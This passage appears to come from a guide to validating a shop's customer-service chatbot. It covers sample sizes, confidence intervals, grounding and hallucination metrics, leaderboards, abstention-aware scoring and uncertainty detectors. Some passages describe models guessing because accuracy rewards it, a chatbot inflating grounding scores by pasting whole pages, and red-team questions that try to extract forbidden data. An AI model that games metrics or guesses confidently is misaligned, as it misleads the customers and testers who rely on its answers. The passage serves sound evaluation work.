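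Even the public version may behave differently for different people. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 American users, who asked the same election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions let the researchers allow for ordinary variation between runs. With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The effect is small, but a test from a blank account would have missed it.

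If the invented shop's chatbot can see a signed-in customer's orders, the validator needs several test accounts, such as one with a recent purchase, one with an expired warranty and one with no orders. The test copy should have the same instructions, documents, filters and model version as the chatbot going live. If there are too many questions to ask without a developer interface, the validator can repeat a few hundred of them in the ordinary chat window and compare the results, much as the nonprofit did.

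### How many questions are enough

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are enough to reveal common faults, but often too small to show whether the chatbot meets a strict pass mark.

Suppose the shop's chatbot makes false statements in 12 of 400 answers about products. The measured rate is 3%, exactly the shop's limit, but another 400 questions would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If many validators repeated the test and calculated such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages:

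[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so the chatbot's true rate could be well below the 3% limit or well above it.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.3% to 4.7%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers this adequate when there are many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred questions. When failures are rare, the number of failures also matters, and 12 is a small number. With no failures, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the chatbot can never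 fail.

If a chatbot gives 400 answers without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers, because a chatbot with that failure rate would get through 400 questions without a failure only about 5% of the time.

The same reasoning gives the size of set needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below a limit:

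| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed if none fail | Cases needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good chatbot can easily fail tests this small by bad luck. The shop's builders had a version that made false statements in 0.7% of its answers about refunds and warranties, within the 1% limit. If 0.7% is its true rate, it has only about one chance in eight of answering 299 questions without a failure. The validator would need roughly 6,000 questions to give this version a four-in-five chance of passing. A shop that can't run that many has to accept less certainty, and should decide how much less before the test.

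Comparing two versions also takes many questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2% requires about 3,800 questions per version, using the usual formula for two independent samples. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces the number, because some questions are hard for both, and the library can account for this.

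Most random samples are too small to catch very rare failures. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure rate. If p is 0.01%, the validator needs about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and about 92,000 for a 99.99% chance. A footnote in IMDA's Starter Kit gives roughly 10,000 cases for a 99.99% chance, which is too low. A sample of that size would contain one failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%.

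At 20,000 questions a month, a 0.01% failure rate would mean two failures. That could be tolerable for a wrong cable length but not for advice that causes a fire. IMDA accepts that brute-force testing may be impractical at this scale and recommends red teaming, in which testers search for failures by adapting their prompts to the chatbot's replies. Red teaming can find dangerous answers that a random sample would miss, but its results can't be used to estimate how often customers will get such answers, because the testers chose their prompts to cause failures.

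### Why five wordings are not five cases

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the validator reaches 400 cases by writing 80 questions in five wordings each, perhaps with typos or slang. If the chatbot has the wrong charger listed for one laptop, it will probably get all five versions of that question wrong, and those five failures will reflect a single fault.

Repeated runs of the same question cause the same problem, and so do different questions drawn from one passage. If retrieval can't find the refund page, every question that depends on it may fail. Statisticians call results that tend to rise or fall together a cluster. This use of the term is unrelated to HCAT's topics.

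The design effect measures how much information clustering costs:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey research for the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of answers per cluster and ρ measures how alike the answers within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With five wordings per question and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 400 answers give about as much information as 133 independent ones.

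The validator can calculate the clustered standard error without guessing ρ. This error measures how much the overall failure rate would typically vary from one set of questions to another. When every question has the same number of wordings, the validator can calculate each question's failure rate, take the standard deviation of those 80 rates, and divide it by √80.

Suppose again that 12 of the 400 answers fail. If they belong to 12 different questions, the clustered standard error is 0.80 percentage points, close to the 0.85 from the ordinary formula. If two questions fail in all five wordings and two others fail once each, the clustered error rises to 1.78 points. The measured failure rate is 3% in both cases, but in the second the 400 answers are only as informative as about 92 independent ones, and a Wilson interval based on 92 answers runs from about 1.0% to 8.8%. Miller found that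 clustered standard errors on popular benchmarks can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones.

Replacing n with this smaller number is a convenient approximation. *evalci* instead repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the results and recalculates the failure rate each time. Neither method is reliable with only a few clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds none of the standard ready-made methods suitable for small clustered sets and instead uses a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

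The test set should still include rewordings of the same question, because they show whether the chatbot can handle the different ways people write. But a validator who can check only 400 answers and wants the most precise estimate of the failure rate should usually use 400 different questions, drawn from as many passages as possible.

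## Measuring hallucination against a source text

If a validator knows which page should support an answer, they can measure grounding by comparing the answer with that page. The invented shop's test set records the right page for each question, so a grader can check an answer about refunds against the refund page.

### Splitting an answer into claims

The first step is to split the answer into claims. A person can do this, or a language model can, using a prompt such as "Please break down the following sentence into independent facts", which is one of several IMDA suggests. In IMDA's example, a chatbot tells a customer that the company will process her full refund within five to seven business days. That sentence contains two claims, one about the amount and one about the time.

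The score depends on how finely the splitter divides an answer into claims. IMDA's example answer has five claims. If the only mistake is the return deadline, four of the five are right and the answer scores 80%. A splitter that kept the refund sentence whole would find only four claims, three of them right, so the same answer would score 75%. A validator comparing two versions of a chatbot should therefore split both sets of answers the same way.

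Splitting can also lose a condition. "You can return the headphones if you haven't used them" should stay in one piece, because "You can return the headphones" is a broader claim than the chatbot made. A person should read a sample of the splits before trusting the scores.

### Precision and completeness

Suppose the shop's refund page reads: "You can return unused goods for a refund within 30 days of delivery. You pay the return postage. We send refunds within seven working days of receiving the goods." A customer asks about returning her headphones. The chatbot's answer contains five claims:

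| Claim in the answer | What the refund page supports |
|---|---|
| You can return the headphones for a refund | Supported |
| You have 30 days from delivery | Supported |
| Return postage is free | Contradicted |
| You must use the original box | Not mentioned |
| The shop sends refunds within seven working days of receiving the goods | Supported |

Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the source supports:

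precision = supported claims ÷ claims made = 3/5 = 60%

Completeness, also called recall, measures what the answer left out. The validator lists the claims that a full answer needs. Here there are four: the shop accepts returns for a refund, the limit is 30 days from delivery, the goods must be unused, and the customer pays the postage. The answer covers only the first two:

completeness = required claims covered ÷ claims required = 2/4 = 50%

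IMDA's completeness formula divides the number of accurate claims in the answer by the number of claims in the expected answer. Here it would give 3/4 = 75%, because it counts the refund's timing, which the validator didn't require. Counting only required claims prevents accurate but unnecessary ones from raising the score, possibly above 100%.

IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may put precision first, since users can ask for more. That works when customers know what is missing, but a customer who has never heard that the goods must be unused has no reason to ask, so the shop should treat such conditions as essential. A chatbot could also score 100% on both measures by pasting in the whole refund page, so high scores don't guarantee a good answer. For summaries, IMDA suggests also comparing the output's length with the source's.

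The shop's pass mark allows a false statement in 1% of answers about returns, refunds and warranties, so the validator has to convert the error rate per claim into an error rate per answer. If each answer contains five claims, 1% of claims are false, and the errors are independent, then 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of answers contain at least one false claim. A chatbot with 99% precision would therefore fail the test. It would pass only if no more than about 0.2% of its claims were false.

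Claims that contradict the source text also need to be counted separately from claims it doesn't mention. The claim about free postage misstates the shop's terms. The advice about the original box may be true, so someone at the shop has to check it before it counts against the pass mark.

### Word overlap and sentence similarity

The graders that take the least computing power count shared words. ROUGE, a family of measures designed for summaries, counts the words or short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. It needs only the two texts, and a computer can score thousands of answers in seconds.

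Suppose the shop cuts its return period, and the page now reads "You must return the headphones within 14 days." The chatbot writes "You must return the headphones within 21 days." Seven of the eight words match, so a word-overlap measure gives the answer 87.5%. A correct answer, "Send them back in a fortnight", shares no words with the page and scores zero. Sudjianto and colleagues object that such measures often miss the meaning and agree poorly with human judgments of free-form text.

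Their procedure, HCAT, compares embeddings instead, the lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. The similarity of an answer sentence a and a source sentence c is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

similarity(a, c) = (a · c) ÷ (|a| × |c|)

Here a · c means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, while |a| and |c| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. HCAT finds the most similar source sentence for each answer sentence, then averages these maximum scores over the answer's k sentences:

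grounding score = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ similarity(aᵢ, cⱼ)

Comparing embeddings recognises many paraphrases but can miss a wrong detail. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three invented ones are enough to show why. The page's sentence about 14 days might be (0.8, 0.6, 0.1), where the first two numbers mostly reflect the subject and phrasing. The false sentence about 21 days is almost the same, at (0.8, 0.6, 0.2), and its similarity to the page's sentence is 0.995. The correct sentence about a fortnight is phrased differently, at (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), and scores only 0.95, so any threshold that passes it also passes the false one.

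Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, traces this weakness to how such embedding models learn. Training places texts close together when they share a topic, vocabulary and sentence structure, whether or not they are true, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit a question about Australia's capital roughly equally well. Marín presents this as a working hypothesis with some experimental support but no general proof. Similarity should work better on inventions that bring in unrelated vocabulary, such as an explanation of gene editing that describes protein folding. It is less likely to catch a single wrong number or a missing "not", which are often the expensive mistakes for a shop.

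Embeddings can also reveal when an answer echoes the question and ignores the source. Marín divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and source. A ratio below 1 suggests the answer is closer to the question. On 10,000 examples from a public benchmark, the ratio averaged 1.18 for grounded answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones. A random grounded answer had a higher ratio than a random hallucinated one about 80% of the time. This result may overstate the method's accuracy, because ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on request, and Marín warns that such text shows traces of the instruction.

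Averaging can also hide a low-scoring sentence. If four sentences score 0.95 and the fifth scores 0.40, the answer still gets 0.84. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore also look for the sentence with the lowest maximum score, which is the most likely to be a hallucination.

To measure completeness, HCAT reverses the comparison and finds the closest answer sentence for every source sentence. This works better for summaries than for short replies. If the refund page also covers gift cards and overseas orders, a good answer about headphones will score badly for leaving out those topics, unless the validator gives the irrelevant sentences little or no weight.

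HCAT's second completeness measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one set of sentences into the other. Sudjianto and colleagues simplify it to the average distance between every answer sentence and every source sentence, which can be above zero even when the answer copies the source exactly. With a two-sentence source, two of the four distances are zero but the other two usually aren't, so the copy appears incomplete. A validator who wants this measure should calculate the true minimum.

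### Entailment models

An entailment model predicts whether a source text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The claim about 21 days contradicts the page, so a good model should label it a contradiction even though most of the words match.

HCAT turns the model's decision into a score. The model represents the source and the answer together as a list of numbers x, and a classifier with learned weights w and a constant b calculates:

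z = w · x + b

D = z ÷ |w|

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D))

D is the distance from the boundary between supported and unsupported statements. The score is 0.88 at D = 2, 0.5 at D = 0 and 0.12 at D = −2. The validator has to compare scores with human ratings to interpret them, because a score of 0.88 doesn't mean an 88% chance that people would call the statement supported.

Entailment models need the source text but no expected answer, and many are small enough to run on a company's own computers. They tend to be less reliable when the support for a statement is spread over several sentences or requires a calculation. For example, if the shop delivered the headphones on 1 March and its return period is 30 days, "You have until 31 March" is correct, but a small model may not add the 30 days. HCAT counts both contradicted and unmentioned statements as possible hallucinations, so a validator who wants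 separate counts needs to keep the model's original three categories.

### Trained detectors and judge models

Some companies train a classifier to detect unsupported text. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has one called HHEM. It compares a summary with its source and gives a score from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Because HHEM checks the summary only against the source, it can measure whether statements are supported but not whether they are true, although the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the score as a measure of "unsupported or false statements".

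This kind of detector is quick and needs no prompt, but a single score for a whole answer doesn't show which claim is wrong. A validator can submit the claims one at a time or use a service that gives more detail. Microsoft's Azure, for example, reports the percentage of an answer that it classifies as ungrounded.

A judge model can both split an answer into claims and check them. DeepEval, an open-source testing tool, has a language model extract every claim from an answer and then decide whether the retrieved text supports each one. A capable judge is more likely than a small classifier to handle the delivery date or a condition two paragraphs away, but it costs more per answer, and its verdict can depend on how the validator words the instructions. If the same model extracts and checks the claims, it won't check any claim it missed during extraction.

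Because these graders make different mistakes, some teams combine them. GPT-Legal, a tool from the Singapore Academy of Law and IMDA, summarises court judgments. Its developers used ROUGE to check legal phrasing, a second measure to check whether the judgment supported each sentence of the summary, and human reviewers to catch subtler errors. The released version highlights weakly supported paragraphs and any name or other entity that is in the summary but not the judgment. A similar rule for numbers would catch the shop's "21 days" with little effort.

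### The Tookitaki test

The testing firm Resaro used a language model together with fixed rules to test FinMate, Tookitaki's assistant for people who investigate suspected money laundering. One part of FinMate summarises the facts behind an alert, and another answers investigators' questions. A summary with the wrong amount or name could lead an investigator to the wrong decision.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), Resaro tested 400 summaries:

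- 200 were in English, from alerts involving anything from one or two people to five or more.
- 100 were in Mandarin.
- 100 came from records that Resaro had deliberately damaged, for instance with misspelled names, negative ages, invalid categories or fields that contradicted each other.

Resaro had no real client data, so it created alert records with known facts. It used a language model to extract the facts from FinMate's summaries. It then compared values such as amounts and dates with the original records using rules, and compared text using a word-overlap measure that gives rare words more weight. Resaro calculated precision and recall from the matches. It also sent the chatbot 300 questions, including attempts to obtain forbidden data. The chatbot's answers had no consistent structure, so the testers wrote their own scripts to extract the facts.

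Neither the AI Verify Foundation's case study nor Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports precision or recall scores, though the latter says the testing helped catch hallucinations. Even a perfect result would have left some doubt about the Mandarin summaries, because the true failure rate could still be about 3% after no failures in 100 independent cases.

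The damaged records also show why grounding alone can be a poor target. If a record gives a customer's age as −5, a summary that repeats the figure is grounded but of little use to an investigator. The expected answer has to specify whether the assistant should repeat the value, leave it out or warn the reader. One lesson from the case study is that the assistant's own instructions should explain how to handle such anomalies.

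Most of the cost was staff time. Resaro spent about 120 hours and Tookitaki about 30, while the direct costs came to 290 Singapore dollars. A partner provided the language models for free, but the case study estimates that they would otherwise have cost about $6. A small company can therefore probably afford a judge model, and should budget mainly for the people who prepare the test cases and check the results.

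Resaro also found that the same language model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on the subject and the structure of the prompt.

### How often detectors agree with people

Researchers test a hallucination detector by comparing its results with human labels. Many test sets contain errors that a model made on request, which may be easier to spot than the ones chatbots make in normal use. FaithBench and RAGTruth instead contain labelled answers in which models made mistakes without being asked to.

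FaithBench deliberately collects difficult summaries. Detectors are usually scored on it by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where random guessing scores 50%. The best detector in the first tests on FaithBench reached only 62%. Marín cites 74–77% for Vectara's 2024 detector, but results from different test sets aren't directly comparable.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) raised the FaithBench figure to 84% with a method called FaithJudge. In FaithJudge, a judge model assesses a new answer after being given examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The best judge was o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and a stronger model may well do better. The shop would have to label its own examples first, and the shop's result could differ considerably from 84%.

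FaithJudge still reported too few hallucinations, especially "benign" ones, which are details that the source doesn't support but that a reader might find harmless. It often labelled summaries containing them as consistent with the source. Human annotators also disagreed most about benign and questionable cases, and the FaithJudge paper found some plain errors in FaithBench's labels. Part of the missing 16% therefore reflects disagreement over what counts as a hallucination. A shop can reduce this disagreement by deciding in advance whether true but unsupported remarks count.

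### Grounding leaderboards

Vectara publishes a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. In November 2025 it introduced a harder version with more than 7,700 articles, some about 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Each model must summarise every article using only the information in it, and HHEM scores the summary.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 3.3%. Several models known for stronger reasoning did worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures are little help to a shop choosing a model in late 2026. But they suggest that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how closely it keeps to a source.

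The hallucination rates were higher for long and complex articles. One of Vectara's examples of a complex text comes from the technical manual of an electronic device, similar to what the invented shop's chatbot has to read. The chatbot might therefore hallucinate more often than a model's average rate suggests. But answering one question about a manual gives a model fewer chances to go wrong than summarising it.

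Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports an answer rate beside it. A model that summarised only 60 of 100 articles and made mistakes in three of those summaries would have a respectable hallucination rate of 5% but an answer rate of only 60%. Vectara's list of the top 25 models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

With 7,700 articles, a measured rate of 3.3% has a sampling error of only about 0.4 percentage points either way. The detector's mistakes could distort the rate much more. A detector with a specificity of 92% would report an 8% hallucination rate for a model that never hallucinated. Differences between models can still be informative if the detector is equally accurate on each, but it may not be, for example if one model paraphrases more freely than another.

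Hallucination rates vary with the grader and the tasks. FaithJudge's leaderboard also covers question answering and writing from structured data, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba.

Google DeepMind (2024) launched its FACTS Grounding benchmark with 1,719 examples. Besides grounding, the benchmark requires answers detailed enough to satisfy the user, so a model can't succeed by saying almost nothing. The best score at launch was 83.6%. Google has since made grounding one part of a wider benchmark, arguing in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) that judging a model's factuality requires a broader range of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro led the first results with 68.8%, according to VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling*.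 That figure combines grounding with answering from memory, searching the web and interpreting images, so the lower score doesn't mean that grounding has deteriorated since 2024. A shop choosing a model for a retrieval chatbot should look at the grounding score alone.

### Separating retrieval failure from generation failure

Vectara's leaderboard gives the model the right text, whereas a shop's chatbot first has to find it. IMDA compares retrieval with an open-book exam. A student may answer wrongly because she opened the wrong chapter (a retrieval failure) or because she misread or ignored the right one (a generation failure).

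To measure retrieval, the validator compares the passages that the chatbot retrieved with those it should have found:

retrieval precision = relevant passages retrieved ÷ passages retrieved

retrieval recall = relevant passages retrieved ÷ relevant passages that exist

Suppose a customer asks for her money back because her headphones crackle. A full answer needs the refund page and the warranty page. The chatbot retrieves five passages: the refund page, three product descriptions and a delivery notice. Its retrieval precision is 1/5 = 20% and its recall is 1/2 = 50%.

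IMDA recommends focusing on recall first, because models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages but can't use passages they never received. If recall is high and the answers are still wrong, too much irrelevant text may be the cause. Retrieving more passages is therefore a crude way to improve recall.

A computer can calculate precision and recall by matching passage labels if someone has recorded the right passages. When a model has written a question from a passage, that passage can serve as the answer key. But if the passage gives refund terms that also appear on a help page, retrieving the help page would wrongly count as a failure, so a person should check for duplicates. Without a key, a judge model can estimate precision by deciding whether each retrieved passage is relevant, but it can't measure recall because nobody has established which relevant passages are missing.

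The validator should then check each answer against both the retrieved passages and the right page. The two results together narrow down the cause:

| Retrieved passages support the answer | Right page supports the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The chatbot worked as intended |
| Yes | No | Retrieval found a wrong or outdated passage, and the model followed it |
| No | Yes | The model answered correctly from memory or by luck |
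| No | No | The model misread or ignored the right page, or guessed without it |

An answer that accurately repeats an outdated passage, such as last year's promotion with a 60-day return period, would still get a good grounding score if the score were based only on the retrieved passages.

The last row has two possible causes. The validator can tell them apart by giving the model the right page directly and asking the question again. Suppose the shop's chatbot fails 20 refund questions, and 14 of the answers become correct when the validator supplies the page. Those 14 suggest a problem with retrieval, and the builders could try dividing the documents differently or searching by both exact words and similar meaning. For the other six, IMDA suggests instructing the model to rely only on the information provided. The builders should then run the same questions more than once.

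## Measuring hallucination without a source text

The invented shop's documents don't answer some questions that customers may ask, such as whether they can take a power bank on a plane, or which charger fits a laptop that the shop stopped selling years ago. If the chatbot answers from what its model learned in training, a grounding test can show only that the documents don't mention the subject. To check whether the answer is true, the validator has to find the right answer elsewhere, or estimate how doubtful the chatbot's answer is without knowing the right one.

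### Questions with known answers

The more reliable way is to ask questions with short, undisputed answers and look those answers up beforehand. The shop's validator could find plenty of these answers, such as charger wattages and connector types, in manufacturers' specifications. Public benchmarks of factual accuracy work the same way. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 questions, including one about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

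The set should include obscure facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why models tend to get them wrong. A model can learn spelling from many examples of the same pattern, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. Under simplified assumptions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong after its initial training is at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

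Later stages of training reduce these errors, so the result doesn't predict how often a finished chatbot will fail. But it suggests that a question about the charger for a discontinued laptop is a harder test than one about the charger for a best-selling phone, whose specifications appear on thousands of web pages.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the chatbot answers correctly. "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, so a chatbot with only a 10% chance of being right still scores better on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The exception, WildBench, could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination.

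Comparing models by accuracy alone can lead a shop to choose the one that misinforms more customers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

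The 2025 paper proposes a scoring rule that makes wrong answers cost something:

- A right answer scores +1.
- An abstention scores 0.
- A wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t).

Here t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then gains 0.75 points and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 on average, so answering and abstaining are equally good. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the 2026 version.)

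Suppose the shop's builders have two versions of the chatbot, and the validator asks each the same 100 questions. Version A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Version B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Their scores depend on the threshold:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
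| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 |

Version A scores higher than Version B only when wrong answers are not penalized. At t = 0.9, a chatbot that abstained every time would score 0, which is higher than either version's score.

Kalai and colleagues think the penalty should ideally match the real harm, but they consider this impractical for public benchmarks because the harm varies with the application and its users. A shop has only one application, so it can at least try to match them. If selling a customer the wrong charger does as much harm as three right answers do good, t should be 0.75.

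The combined score can still be misleading. With t = 0.75, a chatbot that gave 20 right answers and abstained on the other 80 questions would also score +20, although four in five customers would get no answer. The rule also deducts as many points for a wrong cable colour as for a wrong voltage. The validator should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and use the combined score mainly to compare versions that meet the shop's limits on both false statements and refusals.

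### Telling the model how answers will be scored

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues add the scoring rule to each question so that models can adjust to the penalty. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

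The same experiment tested a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. When the questions didn't mention scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer chasing a place in an accuracy ranking would have had a reason not to use it. With the scoring rule stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

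Customers won't attach a scoring rule to their questions. If the validator adds one for the test, the builders should put the same rule in the live chatbot's system prompt. Otherwise the test measures a more cautious chatbot than the one customers will use.

### Recent results

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on questions about business, law, health, science, software and other subjects, and counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% wrongly, and the remaining 9% are partial answers or abstentions.

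With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score about 79 − 36 = 43. With a penalty of 9, they would score about −29, though the model might have abstained more often if its instructions had mentioned such a heavy penalty.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which has an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

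This formula leaves out right answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is roughly 12/21 = 57%, even though only about 12% of all its answers are wrong. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share the lowest rate, 4%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that probably declined to answer almost everything. The shop's pass mark for product questions is a share of all answers, so the 12% is the figure to compare with it. Even that figure comes from deliberately difficult questions that have little to do with chargers.

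Earlier results show how high accuracy can hide guessing. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 57%. Its net score was only 20, which means it answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was less accurate but had a net score of 33.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best net scores were slightly above zero. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 67 comes from a harder set. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the high scores, because in October 2026 average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the published and private questions.

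On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the model's reported hallucination rate, which it had first published as 4.2%, according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by "a few percentage points" depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That variation is about as large as the rate itself, so the shop's validator should record the model version and settings with every result.

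### Asking the same question several times

Researchers have looked for signs of error that need no answer key, because a key takes time to write and covers only the questions in the test set. One sign is disagreement between repeated answers to the same question. A model that has learned a fact well should give the same answer each time, while invented details are more likely to vary.

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, looks for contradictions between a chatbot's answers:

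1. Ask the question and keep the reply as the main answer.
2. Ask the same question again, for example ten times, with random word choice switched on.
3. Have an entailment model estimate, for each sentence of the main answer, how likely it is that each of the other ten answers contradicts it.
4. Average those ten probabilities. The higher the average, the more doubtful the sentence.

Suppose the shop's chatbot says that an old laptop needs a 65-watt charger. If three of the ten repeated answers clearly contradict this and seven agree, the sentence scores about 0.3.

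Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the meanings of the answers are spread:

1. Ask the question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "65 W" and "a sixty-five-watt charger" form one group.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group, p.
4. Calculate the entropy:

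entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If seven of ten answers give 65 watts, two give 45 and one gives 90, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10 = 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

As with entailment scores, the validator needs some answers that people have marked to choose the entropy above which an answer counts as doubtful. The method suits only questions with one right answer. If a customer asks for a headphone recommendation, ten replies could name ten products without saying anything false. The randomness setting also matters, because if the software always picks the most likely word, all ten answers may be identical and the entropy 0, whether or not they are true.

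Repeated sampling is also expensive. Ten extra answers to each of 2,000 questions means 20,000 more calls to the chatbot.

### Errors that survive repetition

If the laptop needs a 90-watt charger and all ten answers give 65 watts, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction either, and sampling more answers doesn't help when the model has learned the wrong fact.

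In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models factual questions in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and randomness settings. They called an error correctable if any variation produced the right answer, and persistent if none did and the model never expressed doubt.

When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent and 62% were correctable. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4%, because the models expressed uncertainty at least once about most of those questions. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of the remaining persistent errors, compared with 35.9% of the correctable ones. Results varied widely between detectors, so these averages are rough.

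A persistent error in this study can consist of different wrong answers. A model may answer 65 watts to one wording of a question and 45 to another, and sampling can catch that inconsistency. The 50.4% therefore measures the blind spot only approximately, but it suggests that detectors are weakest on the errors a model states most firmly.

Kim and colleagues also found that the detectors gave their highest scores to answers that admitted uncertainty, such as "I am not sure, but maybe 65 watts". Such an answer is less dangerous than a confident error because a customer can see that she should check it. A detector could look effective just by flagging abstentions and hedged answers, so the validator should remove these before calculating how many confident errors it catches.

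### Token probabilities

As a language model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some detectors use these numbers to estimate doubt from a single answer. The simplest is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. If an answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.11. If one token, perhaps the wattage, has a probability of 0.2 instead, the perplexity rises to 1.83.

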